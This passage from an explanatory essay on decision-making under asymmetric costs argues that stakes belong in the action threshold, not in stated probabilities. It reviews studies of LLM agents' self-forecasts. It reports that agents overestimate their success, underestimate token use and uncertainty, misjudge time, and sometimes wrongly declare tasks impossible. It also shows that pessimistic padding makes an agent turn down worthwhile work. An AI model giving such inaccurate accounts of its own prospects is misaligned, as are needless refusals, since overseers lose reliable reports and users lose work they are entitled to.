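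The lowered number helps only the first user, whose threshold is wrong for the stakes and who may be unable to change it. The user with the copy gives up a worthwhile rehearsal, which might have revealed why one migration in five fails. The user with the correct rule counts the harm of failure twice. If the agent divides the odds by 9, a migration needs original odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 98.8 percent, to pass a threshold of 0.9.

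Lowering the probability is cautious only when declining is the safe option, and otherwise it can push a decision in the dangerous direction. In the failing server example, the threshold was 40 percent, so the right decision at an 80 percent chance of success was to start. If the reported chance is lowered to 31 percent, a user who applies the same threshold will wait and lose 5 units, when starting would have lost 1 unit on average.

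As with a margin in minutes, people can undo the adjustment only if they know its size. Here, they would multiply the odds by nine. For everyone else, the lowered number is a bad forecast. When 80 percent of migrations succeed, reporting 31 percent gives an expected Brier score of about 0.40, compared with 0.16 for the best estimate and 0.25 for always reporting 50 percent.

### Scoring rules that punish overconfidence more

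Asymmetric loss calls for a biased point forecast, but an asymmetric scoring rule does not call for a biased probability as long as the rule is proper. Robert Winkler, a decision theorist, developed a family of asymmetric proper scoring rules in *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994). Under the usual rules, a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets its worst expected score on events with a 50 percent chance. Winkler's rules can move that low point to another probability, which makes scores more comparable between situations and a better measure of skill. He applied one of these rules to a large set of rain forecasts by the US National Weather Service.

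It is possible to construct a simple asymmetric rule that shows why no bias is needed. Let the penalty for a stated probability q be 2q³ if the migration fails and 1 − 3q² + 2q³ if it succeeds. An agent that states 100 percent and fails gets a penalty of 2, while one that states 0 percent and succeeds gets a penalty of 1, so false confidence is twice as bad as false pessimism. If the best estimate is p, the expected penalty is

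2q³ − 3pq² + p.

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to the reported probability q is 6q(q − p), where p is the agent's best estimate, so the expected penalty is lowest when q = p. With a best estimate of 80 percent, the agent expects a penalty of 0.29 if it reports 80 percent, 0.37 if it reports 60 percent, and 0.40 if it reports 100 percent. The heavier penalty for false confidence makes overstatement worse, but understatement still raises the expected penalty.

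An evaluator who just multiplies the penalty for failures will get a different result. Suppose the evaluator uses the Brier score but counts it nine times whenever a migration fails. The expected penalty is now 9(1 − p)q² + p(1 − q)², and the report that minimizes it is

q = p / (p + 9(1 − p)).

For a best estimate of 80 percent, this again gives 31 percent. The evaluator may have meant only to emphasize the cases that matter, but the weighting makes the score improper and gives the agent a reason to divide the odds it reports by nine. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, warn against weighting a proper score by the outcome in this way.

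They also examine the extreme version, in which people look at forecasts only after a disaster. In a simulation, they compared an ideal forecaster with one that deliberately added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the biased one. But when they kept only the largest 5 percent of outcomes, the biased forecaster did better, with an error of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the ideal forecaster. A company that reviews an agent's forecasts only when a migration has failed will likewise prefer an agent that always predicts failure.

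### How margins compound

A designer may add some caution to each step of a large task, and these reductions compound. Suppose a migration has ten independent steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, and every step has to work. The chance that all ten succeed is about 60 percent. If the agent lowers its estimate for each step to 90 percent, its overall estimate falls to 35 percent. When success would gain as much as failure would lose, the agent should start if the chance of success is above 50 percent, so the lowered estimate wrongly stops it. In longer tasks, a smaller reduction per step has about the same effect. With fifty steps, lowering each estimate from 99 percent to 98 takes the overall estimate from about 60 percent to 36.

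Durations have the same problem. Suppose each of the ten steps takes 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the durations are independent and normally distributed. The total has a mean of 100 minutes and a standard deviation of only 3 × √10, or about 9.5 minutes, because slow and fast steps partly cancel out. Its 90 percent quantile is therefore about 112 minutes. But the 90 percent quantile of a single step is about 13.8 minutes, and ten of those add up to 138. The whole migration would exceed 138 minutes only about once in 40,000 attempts.

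If a minute of overrun is nine times as bad as an idle minute, the expected loss is about 17 units with 112 minutes reserved. Reserving 138 minutes, which includes the ten separate margins, is no better than reserving 100 minutes with no margin, because the expected loss is about 38 units in both cases.

Risk analysts have studied this problem since at least the early 1990s. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) shows that when a risk is the product of several independent inputs, using a high percentile for each gives an even higher percentile for the risk, sometimes substantially higher. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) proposes ways to measure the difference. Such compounding can defeat an explicit policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency had decided that after a polluted site was cleaned up, no more than 5 to 10 percent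 of the people exposed should face a cancer risk above its target. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the agency then issued guidance whose methods and exposure assumptions distorted that standard.

Adding the steps' quantiles would be correct if all the steps ran late together, for instance because they all used the same overloaded network. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of steps, the 90 percent quantile of the total would be about 123 minutes. The right margin therefore depends on how the steps' delays are correlated, which no one can work out from ten padded numbers. The agent should combine its best estimates for the steps, including what it knows about shared causes, and apply the cost ratio once, to the total.

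Caution can also build up along a chain of agents. If a coding agent divides its odds of success by nine, a supervising agent divides them by nine again, and the user then applies a threshold of 0.9, the migration will go ahead only if the original estimate was above 99.8 percent. Each of the three responds correctly to the same potential harm, but does so without information about the others' adjustments.

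### Can language models keep the estimate and the threshold apart?

All this assumes that an agent can hold its estimate fixed and change only its decision. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models available in late 2025. The models earned 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for abstaining, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. Their stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, which is what decision theory recommends. But their willingness to answer barely changed either, even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice for most questions. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

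The researchers then decided for the models whether to answer, by applying the threshold to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects, this improved the results of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models still scored below the zero they would have got by never answering, because they were too confident and a correct threshold can't make up for a badly wrong estimate.

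Smaller models have trouble both keeping costs out of their forecasts and acting consistently with those forecasts. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for a probability based on the evidence alone, then presented the same evidence with costs attached. In one case, the models estimated the probability that a student would drop out. Unnecessary support would cost 100 and failing to help a student who dropped out would cost 1,000, so offering support was worthwhile above a probability of about 9 percent. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, adding the costs moved their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation would explain. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had just stated.

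The researchers reduced both faults by training each model to repeat its original probability and choose the action that followed from it. The probability shifts fell to between 2 and 12 points, and the decisions improved. However, the models that answered without reasoning still made the wrong choice 16 to 43 percent of the time when the costs came in a form absent from their training.

Models may be better at following a stated threshold than at working one out from a penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave thresholds directly to Google's Gemma 27B, which abstained more as they rose. But the model gave too little weight to its own confidence, as an extra percentage point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold. An agent's designer can avoid this problem by comparing the probability with L/(L + G) in one line of ordinary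 code outside the model.

### One forecast for users with unknown stakes

An agent that provides forecasts to many people can't know what each of them has at stake. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proposes that such a forecaster aim for a low *U-calibration error*. This measure assumes that users trust each forecast and take whichever action is best if it is correct. A user's *regret* is how much less they earn in total than they would have earned from a constant forecast equal to the base rate. The U-calibration error is the largest regret that any user could have, as long as their payoffs stay within fixed limits.

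Doing well on one scoring rule does not guarantee a low U-calibration error. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this with a user who bets at 9-to-1 odds, and the same example works for migrations. Suppose that 50 of 100 migrations succeed. A forecaster states either 100 percent or 0 percent each time, and is right about 40 of the successes and 40 of the failures. Its mean Brier score is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 for always stating 50 percent. Now suppose a company gains 1 from each success and loses 9 from each failure, so its threshold for starting a migration is 0.9. It will start the 50 migrations forecast at 100 percent, of which 40 succeed and 10 fail, for a net loss of 50. With a constant forecast of 50 percent, it would have started none and lost nothing.

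If the forecaster had stated 80 and 20 percent instead, the company would have declined all 100 migrations, and users with lower stakes could still have started the more promising ones. Kleinberg and colleagues show that calibration protects every user, whatever their threshold. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a user's average regret is at most four times the average calibration error, so an error of 2 percentage points means an average regret of at most 0.08.

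Dividing the odds by nine removes this protection. When 80 percent of migrations succeed, a forecaster that reports 31 percent for all of them is 49 points too low. The user who rehearses on a copy declines every time and has a regret of 0.6 per migration. This user would have done better without the forecaster, knowing only how often migrations succeed.

Perfect calibration isn't strictly necessary. Suppose that half of all migrations succeed, and a forecaster says 50 percent each time but adds a tiny amount for each success and subtracts a tiny amount for each failure, never using the same amount twice. Each exact number then occurs only once and is far from the outcome of 0 or 1, so the calibration error is very large, yet the changes can only help users. U-calibration is a weaker standard than calibration and is easier to reach. Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm whose U-calibration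 error grows no faster than the square root of the number of forecasts, a rate that no algorithm can guarantee for calibration error. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a single algorithm that nearly matches this rate for every bounded proper scoring rule and does much better for smooth ones such as the Brier score.

These guarantees concern long-run averages, and the benchmark is low. A forecaster that always states the correct base rate meets it, even though it cannot tell likely successes from likely failures. The theory also assumes that forecasts don't influence outcomes. Many tasks have more than two outcomes. A migration, for example, might succeed, fail harmlessly, or fail and destroy data. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a forecaster can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still mislead a user whose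 decision depends on several outcomes at once.

### Backing a single forecast with a bet

A long-run average may not be very reassuring to a company with one migration to run. The company would like to know that this particular 95 percent forecast is right, but Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) proved in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* that no test on finite data can establish this for a forecaster that doesn't randomize its forecasts. Each migration happens only once, so nobody can observe its individual success rate.

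*Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2021) proposes that the forecaster offer bets at the odds it states. In the paper's example, Alice gains $10 if a medical product works for her and loses $2 if it doesn't. The forecaster gives it a 50 percent chance of working, so she expects to gain $4. She then bets against the product, paying the forecaster $6 if it works and receiving $6 if it doesn't. With the bet, she gains $4 either way, even if the 50 percent forecast was wrong.

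Suppose the agent's provider states a 95 percent chance that the migration will succeed, which makes starting it worth 0.5 units on average. The company agrees to pay the provider 0.5 units if the migration succeeds and to receive 9.5 if it fails, so it ends up with 0.5 either way. The bet is worth 10 units more to the company if the migration fails than if it succeeds, which cancels the 10-unit difference between the company's gain from success and its loss from failure. The company has to know its own stakes to choose this bet, but the provider doesn't need to know them.

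If the true chance of success is 80 percent, the provider's overconfidence loses it 1.5 units on average. Zhao and Ermon cap the size of the bets and give the forecaster an algorithm that adjusts its forecasts based on past gains and losses. They prove that its average loss then tends to zero, even if some customers know more than it does and try to exploit it. They also simulated an airline that offered such bets on flight delays, using real data from 2015. The airline's revenue rose, and so did the combined benefit to the airline and its passengers. However, the passengers were also simulated, and the gain came from those the researchers had programmed to assume the worst about any forecast without a bet.

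Such bets do less to discourage understatement. Suppose the true chance of success is 95 percent but the provider states 92. Starting is still worthwhile, and the company insures itself by paying 0.8 on success and receiving 9.2 on failure. The company now keeps 0.2 units instead of 0.5, and the provider makes an average profit of 0.3. Zhao and Ermon's algorithm is designed to break even, which would remove this profit over time, but a provider that wanted the profit could use a different algorithm. A customer who knew the true chance could bet on success instead, though few customers would have better information than the provider. Payments also can't make up for some losses, such as the loss of a patient's medical history.

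### When nobody can state the costs

Setting a threshold requires someone to say how bad failure would be compared with the benefit of success, and often nobody can. A company may not know what losing its customer records would cost, or its managers may refuse to put a price on a risk to someone's safety. An agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. A designer might argue that in such cases it is better to make all the agent's probabilities slightly pessimistic than to rely on a comparison nobody has made.

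Any particular amount of pessimism implies a ratio between how bad failure is and how good success is. Someone who divides the odds of success by nine and acts above 50 percent implicitly treats failure as nine times as bad as success is good. If the ratio is a guess, it is better to put it in the threshold, where people can see it and change it for the next task, than in a probability that looks like a statement about the evidence.

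The decision also requires less information than the objection suggests. With a best estimate of 80 percent, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so starting is worthwhile only if the loss from failure is less than four times the gain from success. A manager who can't say whether the loss would be nine or ninety times the gain can still see that it would be more than four times the gain, and decline. The agent can report this break-even ratio along with its estimate. Managers who won't weigh safety against other gains can still set a minimum chance of success, such as 99 percent.

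When even a rough comparison of the costs is impossible, Yamin and colleagues argue that a model should give its probability, say which cost is missing and make no decision. They tested this by replacing one or both costs with irrelevant details of the same length. In the student's case, for example, the model was told that the support would take 45 minutes, but not what it would cost if it proved unnecessary. Without training or time to reason, the six models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11 to 43 percent of cases. After training, one model was correct in 85 percent of cases and the others in at least 93 percent.

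This doesn't fully answer the case of the agent working overnight, because making no decision has the same effect as declining, which could be the worse mistake when a server is failing. The company has to choose a default threshold for each kind of task in advance, based on a rough guess about how bad each mistake would be. Lowering the probability would require the same guess, and would also give the engineer who reads the log in the morning a wrong figure for the chance of success.

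## How accurate AI agents are about their own success and costs

The calculations so far assumed that the agent's best estimate was correct, but real agents' estimates seldom are. Language models usually overestimate how likely they are to succeed, though most are better than chance at telling the tasks they can do from those they can't. They also tend to underestimate how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for) a task will use and, in the most recent tests, to overestimate how long it will take.

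### Forecasts before the work starts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks. They told each model not to solve the task yet, and warned it that failing after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task in a separate session.

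Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so they discriminated better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models also had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

These forecasts were first impressions, because the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep a model from solving the whole task before giving its forecast.

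Agents that work on a computer's command line are overconfident too. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large model with openly available weights, with two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. They ran each model 32 times on each task so they could compare its forecast with a success rate instead of a single outcome. The table gives the results for TBLite, an easier set of 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of 89.

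| Model | Success rate, easier set | Overconfidence, easier set | Success rate, harder set | Overconfidence, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73 percent | 13 points | 62 percent | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55 percent | 22 points | 32 percent | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42 percent | 38 points | 22 percent | 41 points |

On the easier set, the models' average forecasts were between about 77 and 86 percent, although their success rates differed by 31 points. The weaker models were therefore more overconfident mostly because they failed more often while forecasting nearly the same success. On one task in the harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

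### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

Barkan and colleagues then tested how models use their forecasts. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, they showed it the result. All earlier contracts and results stayed in the model's context.

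To make exactly half of the tasks solvable, the researchers took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and built one sequence for each of the 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and received slightly modified sequences. On average, a model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would earn nothing, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. Telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones was probably easier here than in ordinary work, because the researchers left out the 676 tasks that some models could do and others couldn't.

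GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate barely changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose, but its AUROC did not improve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than at the start, mostly by accepting fewer contracts, since their discrimination improved only slightly. Every model's average forecast was still above 50 percent at the ninth contract.

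Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models acted on their forecasts by looking for an action threshold that would explain each model's choices. They let the threshold depend on how much the model had won or lost so far. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions, so the choices were roughly rational given the forecasts.

The thresholds also showed how much more weight the models gave to losses than to gains. When a win and a loss are both $1, a model maximizing expected profit should accept at any chance of success above 50 percent, but all the models tended to have higher thresholds. A threshold of 70 percent, for example, means giving a $1 loss about 2.3 times as much weight as a $1 gain. Some of this caution may have come from the prompt, which told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

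Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about the right number of contracts because its high threshold for accepting them offset its inflated forecasts. Its decisions alone could make it look well calibrated and indifferent to risk. The two errors cancel only at these stakes. If a failure cost $9 instead of $1, the model would need a much higher threshold. If an engineer corrected the forecasts but left the threshold alone, the model would turn down profitable work.

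An agent probably wouldn't raise its threshold for acting if the penalty for failure rose. Wang and colleagues found that models hardly changed their willingness to answer when the penalty for a wrong answer increased. Barkan and colleagues found that models apply a threshold consistently, but they kept the stakes fixed, so their experiment doesn't show that models can choose the right threshold.

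### What a cautious adjustment can repair

A model can earn more without discriminating better because overconfidence and poor discrimination do different kinds of harm. Suppose an agent is offered 100 contracts and can complete 50 of them. It forecasts a 95 percent chance of success on 45 contracts and can complete 30 of those. It forecasts 70 percent on the other 55 and can complete 20. Its average forecast is about 81 percent, so it is overconfident by 31 points, and its AUROC is 0.65. The table shows its total profit under different adjustments if it always uses the correct threshold for the stakes.

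| Forecasts for the two groups | Calibrated? | AUROC | Profit if a failure costs $1 | Profit if a failure costs $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 and 70 percent, as stated | no | 0.65 | $0 | −$105 |
| 67 and 36 percent, matching actual success rates | yes | 0.65 | $15 | $0 |
| 45 and 20 percent, a cut of 50 points | no | 0.65 | $0 | $0 |
| 100 percent for tasks it can do, 0 for the rest | yes | 1 | $50 | $50 |

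When a failure costs $1, correcting the forecasts makes the agent decline the second group and earn $15. When a failure costs $9, the correction prevents a loss of $105 but can't produce a profit, because neither group has a success rate above 90%. To make a profit, the agent would have to find a group of tasks that does, and lowering the forecasts can't help with that because it leaves the tasks ranked in the same order. Lowering them too far also makes the agent miss the $15 it could have earned when a failure costs $1.

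Suvarna and colleagues' figures suggest that some agents' forecasts would contain little useful information even with the overconfidence removed. The paper does not report AUROC, but its Brier scores (lower is better) allow a rough check. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, Tmax-9B about 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B about 0.40. Each model would have done better by always forecasting its own average success rate, with scores of about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively.

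Subtracting a model's average overconfidence from each of its forecasts lowers its Brier score by the square of that amount. The scores would then be about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, roughly as good as forecasting each model's overall success rate for every task. A more flexible correction might do better, for example if a model ranks tasks well but its forecasts are too far apart.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. One is telling which tasks an agent will fail. This helps a company decide which migrations to give the agent. The other is telling which of several attempts at the same task will fail, which helps the company decide when to interrupt a migration.

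### Do forecasts improve as the work proceeds?

An agent's forecasts should improve as it works, because it sees error messages and test results that weren't available at the start. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software. Ten models each attempted the tasks, with a limit of 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per task. After each call, the model estimated its chance of succeeding by the end. In the prompt, the researchers told each model that they were evaluating its estimates and not its repairs.

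All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their solutions than after their first tool call. The two models from each company that used step-by-step reasoning did no better than the rest, so switching off reasoning probably doesn't explain the overconfidence in the earlier experiments.

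The Sonnet models' discrimination, meaning their ability to tell tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would complete, which opened a gap between those tasks and the ones they would fail. Confidence on the failing tasks then rose more slowly, and the gap closed. An agent can apparently take having done a lot of work as a sign that the work is going well.

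Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that agents also recognize failure late. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, question answering with a search tool (Search-R1), software repair, and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage. They first recorded each agent working without a budget limit. Then they showed the same model each unfinished stage of the recording and asked it either to give a range for the budget it still needed or to declare the task impossible. Using recordings kept the tokens used for forecasting out of the total the model was forecasting.

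In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70 percent of the time when they had used 60 percent of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. On the search questions, three of the five models scored zero at identifying runs that would fail. *Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise concludes that early measures of uncertainty cannot predict failure in long research tasks.

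Late warnings can still be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible.

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58 percent | 64 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 percent | 56 percent | 2.8 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 percent | 50 percent | 3.3 percent |
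| Qwen3-235B | 46 percent | 39 percent | 4.9 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37 percent | 28 percent | 2.2 percent |

The false-alarm column gives the share of individual forecasts during successful runs that wrongly declared the task impossible. Stopping at the first such forecast lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

In the table, GPT-5.2 saved more tokens than Gemini but raised more than twice as many false alarms, so it may simply be quicker to declare a task impossible. Qwen3 saved fewer tokens than Gemini and raised more false alarms, which suggests it is worse than Gemini at telling which runs will fail. Making Qwen3 more or less cautious would change how many warnings it gives but wouldn't close that gap. The comparison is approximate because each model judged its own runs.

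Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks succeed and every full run uses the same number of tokens. A policy that saves half the tokens in the 40 failed runs saves the equivalent of 20 full runs. If it also stops three runs that would have succeeded, it is a net gain only if each success is worth less than the tokens used in about seven full runs. That may be true for a routine search but not for an urgent software repair. For a live migration, the company would also have to consider the damage from a failure and the danger of stopping halfway.

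### Too few tokens

Agents usually underestimate how many tokens or other resources they will need. Lin and colleagues asked models to give a range for how much more of their budget they would need, and in all 20 combinations of model and environment, the ranges were too low more often than too high. The budget was tokens in three of the environments, and money, time and storage in the warehouse environment. The weaker models in each environment were more optimistic. Gemini's ranges in the warehouse were the most accurate, but they contained the true value only half the time.

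Models that were better at a task were not much better at estimating its budget (the correlation was about 0.35). On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 76 percent, but its estimated ranges contained the true value 23 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to forecast their token use on 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each agent could inspect the code and run preliminary commands before forecasting. All eight underestimated their use, especially of input tokens (those a model reads).

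The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so a straight-line fit to those forecasts would explain about 15 percent of the variation between tasks. Correlation measures something similar to discrimination, and multiplying every forecast by the same number doesn't change it. Doubling an agent's token forecasts could therefore offset the underestimation, but it wouldn't help a company predict which tasks will be expensive.

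Rereading probably explains much of the shortfall. At each step, an agent typically rereads the whole conversation so far, including earlier commands and their output. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, the agent reads a total of 110,000 tokens over 10 steps but 420,000 over 20. An agent that expects half as many steps as it needs will therefore forecast only about a quarter of the tokens.

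Some of the error is unavoidable, because an agent can't be expected to know in advance whether it will spend an hour on a false lead. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on each task, and the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Developers' ratings of a task's difficulty were only weakly related to the number of tokens agents used.

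Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to forecast a task as to do it. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many tokens to forecast a task as to do it, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6 percent as many. A small, low-stakes task may be cheaper to try than to forecast carefully.

### Can an outside forecaster do better?

A company could use a separate program that forecasts costs from records of earlier runs. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents such a program and tests it on 11,712 recorded runs by six models on 240 tasks. The program divides a run into segments and estimates how much text each one will add to the conversation, since the model rereads that text at every later step. It updates its forecast as the run proceeds, without querying the language model.

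Before the run, the forecasting method had little advantage. For GPT-5.4 on software repair, its average error was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent's own forecasts. Across all models and task types, it was on average 2 percent worse at the start than the best of four rival methods. During the run, its error for GPT-5.4 fell to 80,000 tokens, while the agent's fell only to 126,000. So the task description may contain little information that helps predict token use, but agents make poor use of what they see once they have started.

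Agents also underestimate their own uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues asked agents for the 5th and 95th percentiles of their token use, a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. At the start of a task, the agents' ranges contained it only 53 percent of the time. Ranges from Ouyang and colleagues' program were about twice as wide and contained it 82 percent of the time.

An agent this sure of its forecasts will set its margins too low, even if its cost ratio is right and its forecasts are unbiased.

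An outside forecaster needs training on similar tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues tested their forecaster on types of task missing from its training data, its error was 31 percent higher than the agents' own at the start of a model call and 47 percent higher when forecasting the rest of the task. After training on 20 tasks of the new type, its error was lower than the agents' by 18 percent and 15 percent, respectively. For a company's first few migrations, the agent's own forecast may therefore be more accurate.

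### Too many minutes

Forecasts of time have a different bias. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds each of 68 short tasks would take them, such as writing a function or summarizing a text. The median forecast was about six times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The other two, both small open models, tended to underestimate, and their forecasts did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

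Garikaparthi suggests that models have learned from their training data how long tasks take people, but have no experience of their own speed. GPT-5 also seemed to judge time by apparent difficulty. In 11 pairs of tasks where the one labelled harder was quicker, it correctly picked the slower task only twice.

More recent models still overestimate, though by less. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 how many minutes they would need for 222 tasks, including coding, web research and automated experiments. They then timed each agent on the same tasks with no time limit.

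| Model | Forecasts that were too high | Average ratio of forecast to actual time | Typical error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 percent | 3 times | a factor of 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66 percent | 1.4 times | a factor of 2.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63 percent | 1.3 times | a factor of 2.6 |

All three gave longer forecasts for longer tasks, roughly in proportion to the actual times. Sol's main error was consistent overestimation, so dividing its forecasts by three would make them considerably more accurate. Astra and Fable had little average bias compared with their typical errors, so a similar correction would help them much less.

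Sol's forecasts alone can't show whether it added a margin on purpose or was wrong about its speed. If Sol were a rational forecaster with linear-linear loss, the method that Elliott and colleagues applied to economic forecasts would treat its answers as an 83 percent quantile. Sol would then consider a minute of overrun about five times as bad as a minute of unused time. But the prompt gave no penalties for either error and didn't specify whether the estimate of how long the task would take should be a mean, a median or another quantile.

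A general instruction to "be cautious" would therefore improve some forecasts and worsen others. Raising a token forecast would usually make it more accurate. But if Sol raised its time forecasts by 32 percent, as when the migration forecast went from 60 minutes to 79, it would reserve about four times as long as it needed. A database could then be taken offline all night for an hour or two of maintenance.

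The right adjustment also depends on the model. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Barkan and colleagues' work, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the studies of token use. Only Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested models close to the strongest of late 2026, and they asked about time, not the chance of success. A company that subtracts 20 points from a new model's success forecasts because an older model was overconfident by 20 could easily make the forecasts less accurate.

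## Correcting a known error versus adding caution

Suppose an agent gives each of its tasks an 80 percent chance of success, and half of them succeed. If it forecasts 50 percent for the next such task, it is correcting a known error. Its record is part of its evidence, so 50 percent is now its best estimate. If it then lowers the forecast to 10 percent because a failure would do great harm, it is adding caution, and the forecast is no longer its best estimate. Both steps lower the forecast, so they are easy to confuse.

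### Testing an adjustment

An adjustment corrects a known error if the stated chances then match the success rate on new tasks. The table applies this test to this agent. As in the database case, caution means dividing the odds of success by nine.

| What the agent does | Forecast | Success rate | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 percent | 50 percent | 0.34 |
| Corrects its error | 50 percent | 50 percent | 0.25 |
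| Adds caution without correcting | 31 percent | 50 percent | 0.29 |
| Corrects, then adds caution | 10 percent | 50 percent | 0.41 |

Adding caution to the uncorrected forecast improves the Brier score from 0.34 to 0.29, but only because the agent was already overconfident. Any forecast between 20 and 80 percent would score better than 80 percent. So an engineer who tells an agent to be more cautious and sees the score improve can't conclude that the agent is now using the right amount of caution.

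A correction also shouldn't depend on the stakes. If the agent is equally overconfident about rehearsals and live migrations, the same correction suits both, whereas a cautious adjustment would be larger for live migrations. If an agent forecasts a 20 percent chance of success on tasks where it succeeds 40 percent of the time, the correction should raise its forecasts, however bad a failure would be.

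The test needs a fair number of tasks. If a perfectly calibrated agent forecasts a 50 percent chance of success on each task, anywhere from 6 to 14 successes in 20 tasks would be unsurprising. Even with 100 tasks, the success rate could easily differ from the forecast by 8 or 9 percentage points by chance.

Agents that learn from failure may become more cautious without correcting much of their overconfidence. Many of the larger models did this in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues.

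### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. For each task, one agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code) and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read files but couldn't run the tests. It made a forecast before the work began, using the task description and the existing code. It then made forecasts at three points during the work and again after reading the finished patch.

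The researchers also tried a prompt that told the agent to look for bugs in the finished patch before estimating its chance of success, instead of asking whether the patch was correct.

| Model and success rate | Forecast | Overconfidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35 percent | Before the work | 35 points | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | Ordinary review | 39 points | 0.42 | 0.58 |
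| | Bug search | 26 points | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22 percent | Before the work | 77 points | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | Ordinary review | 55 points | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | Bug search | 40 points | 0.53 | 0.57 |
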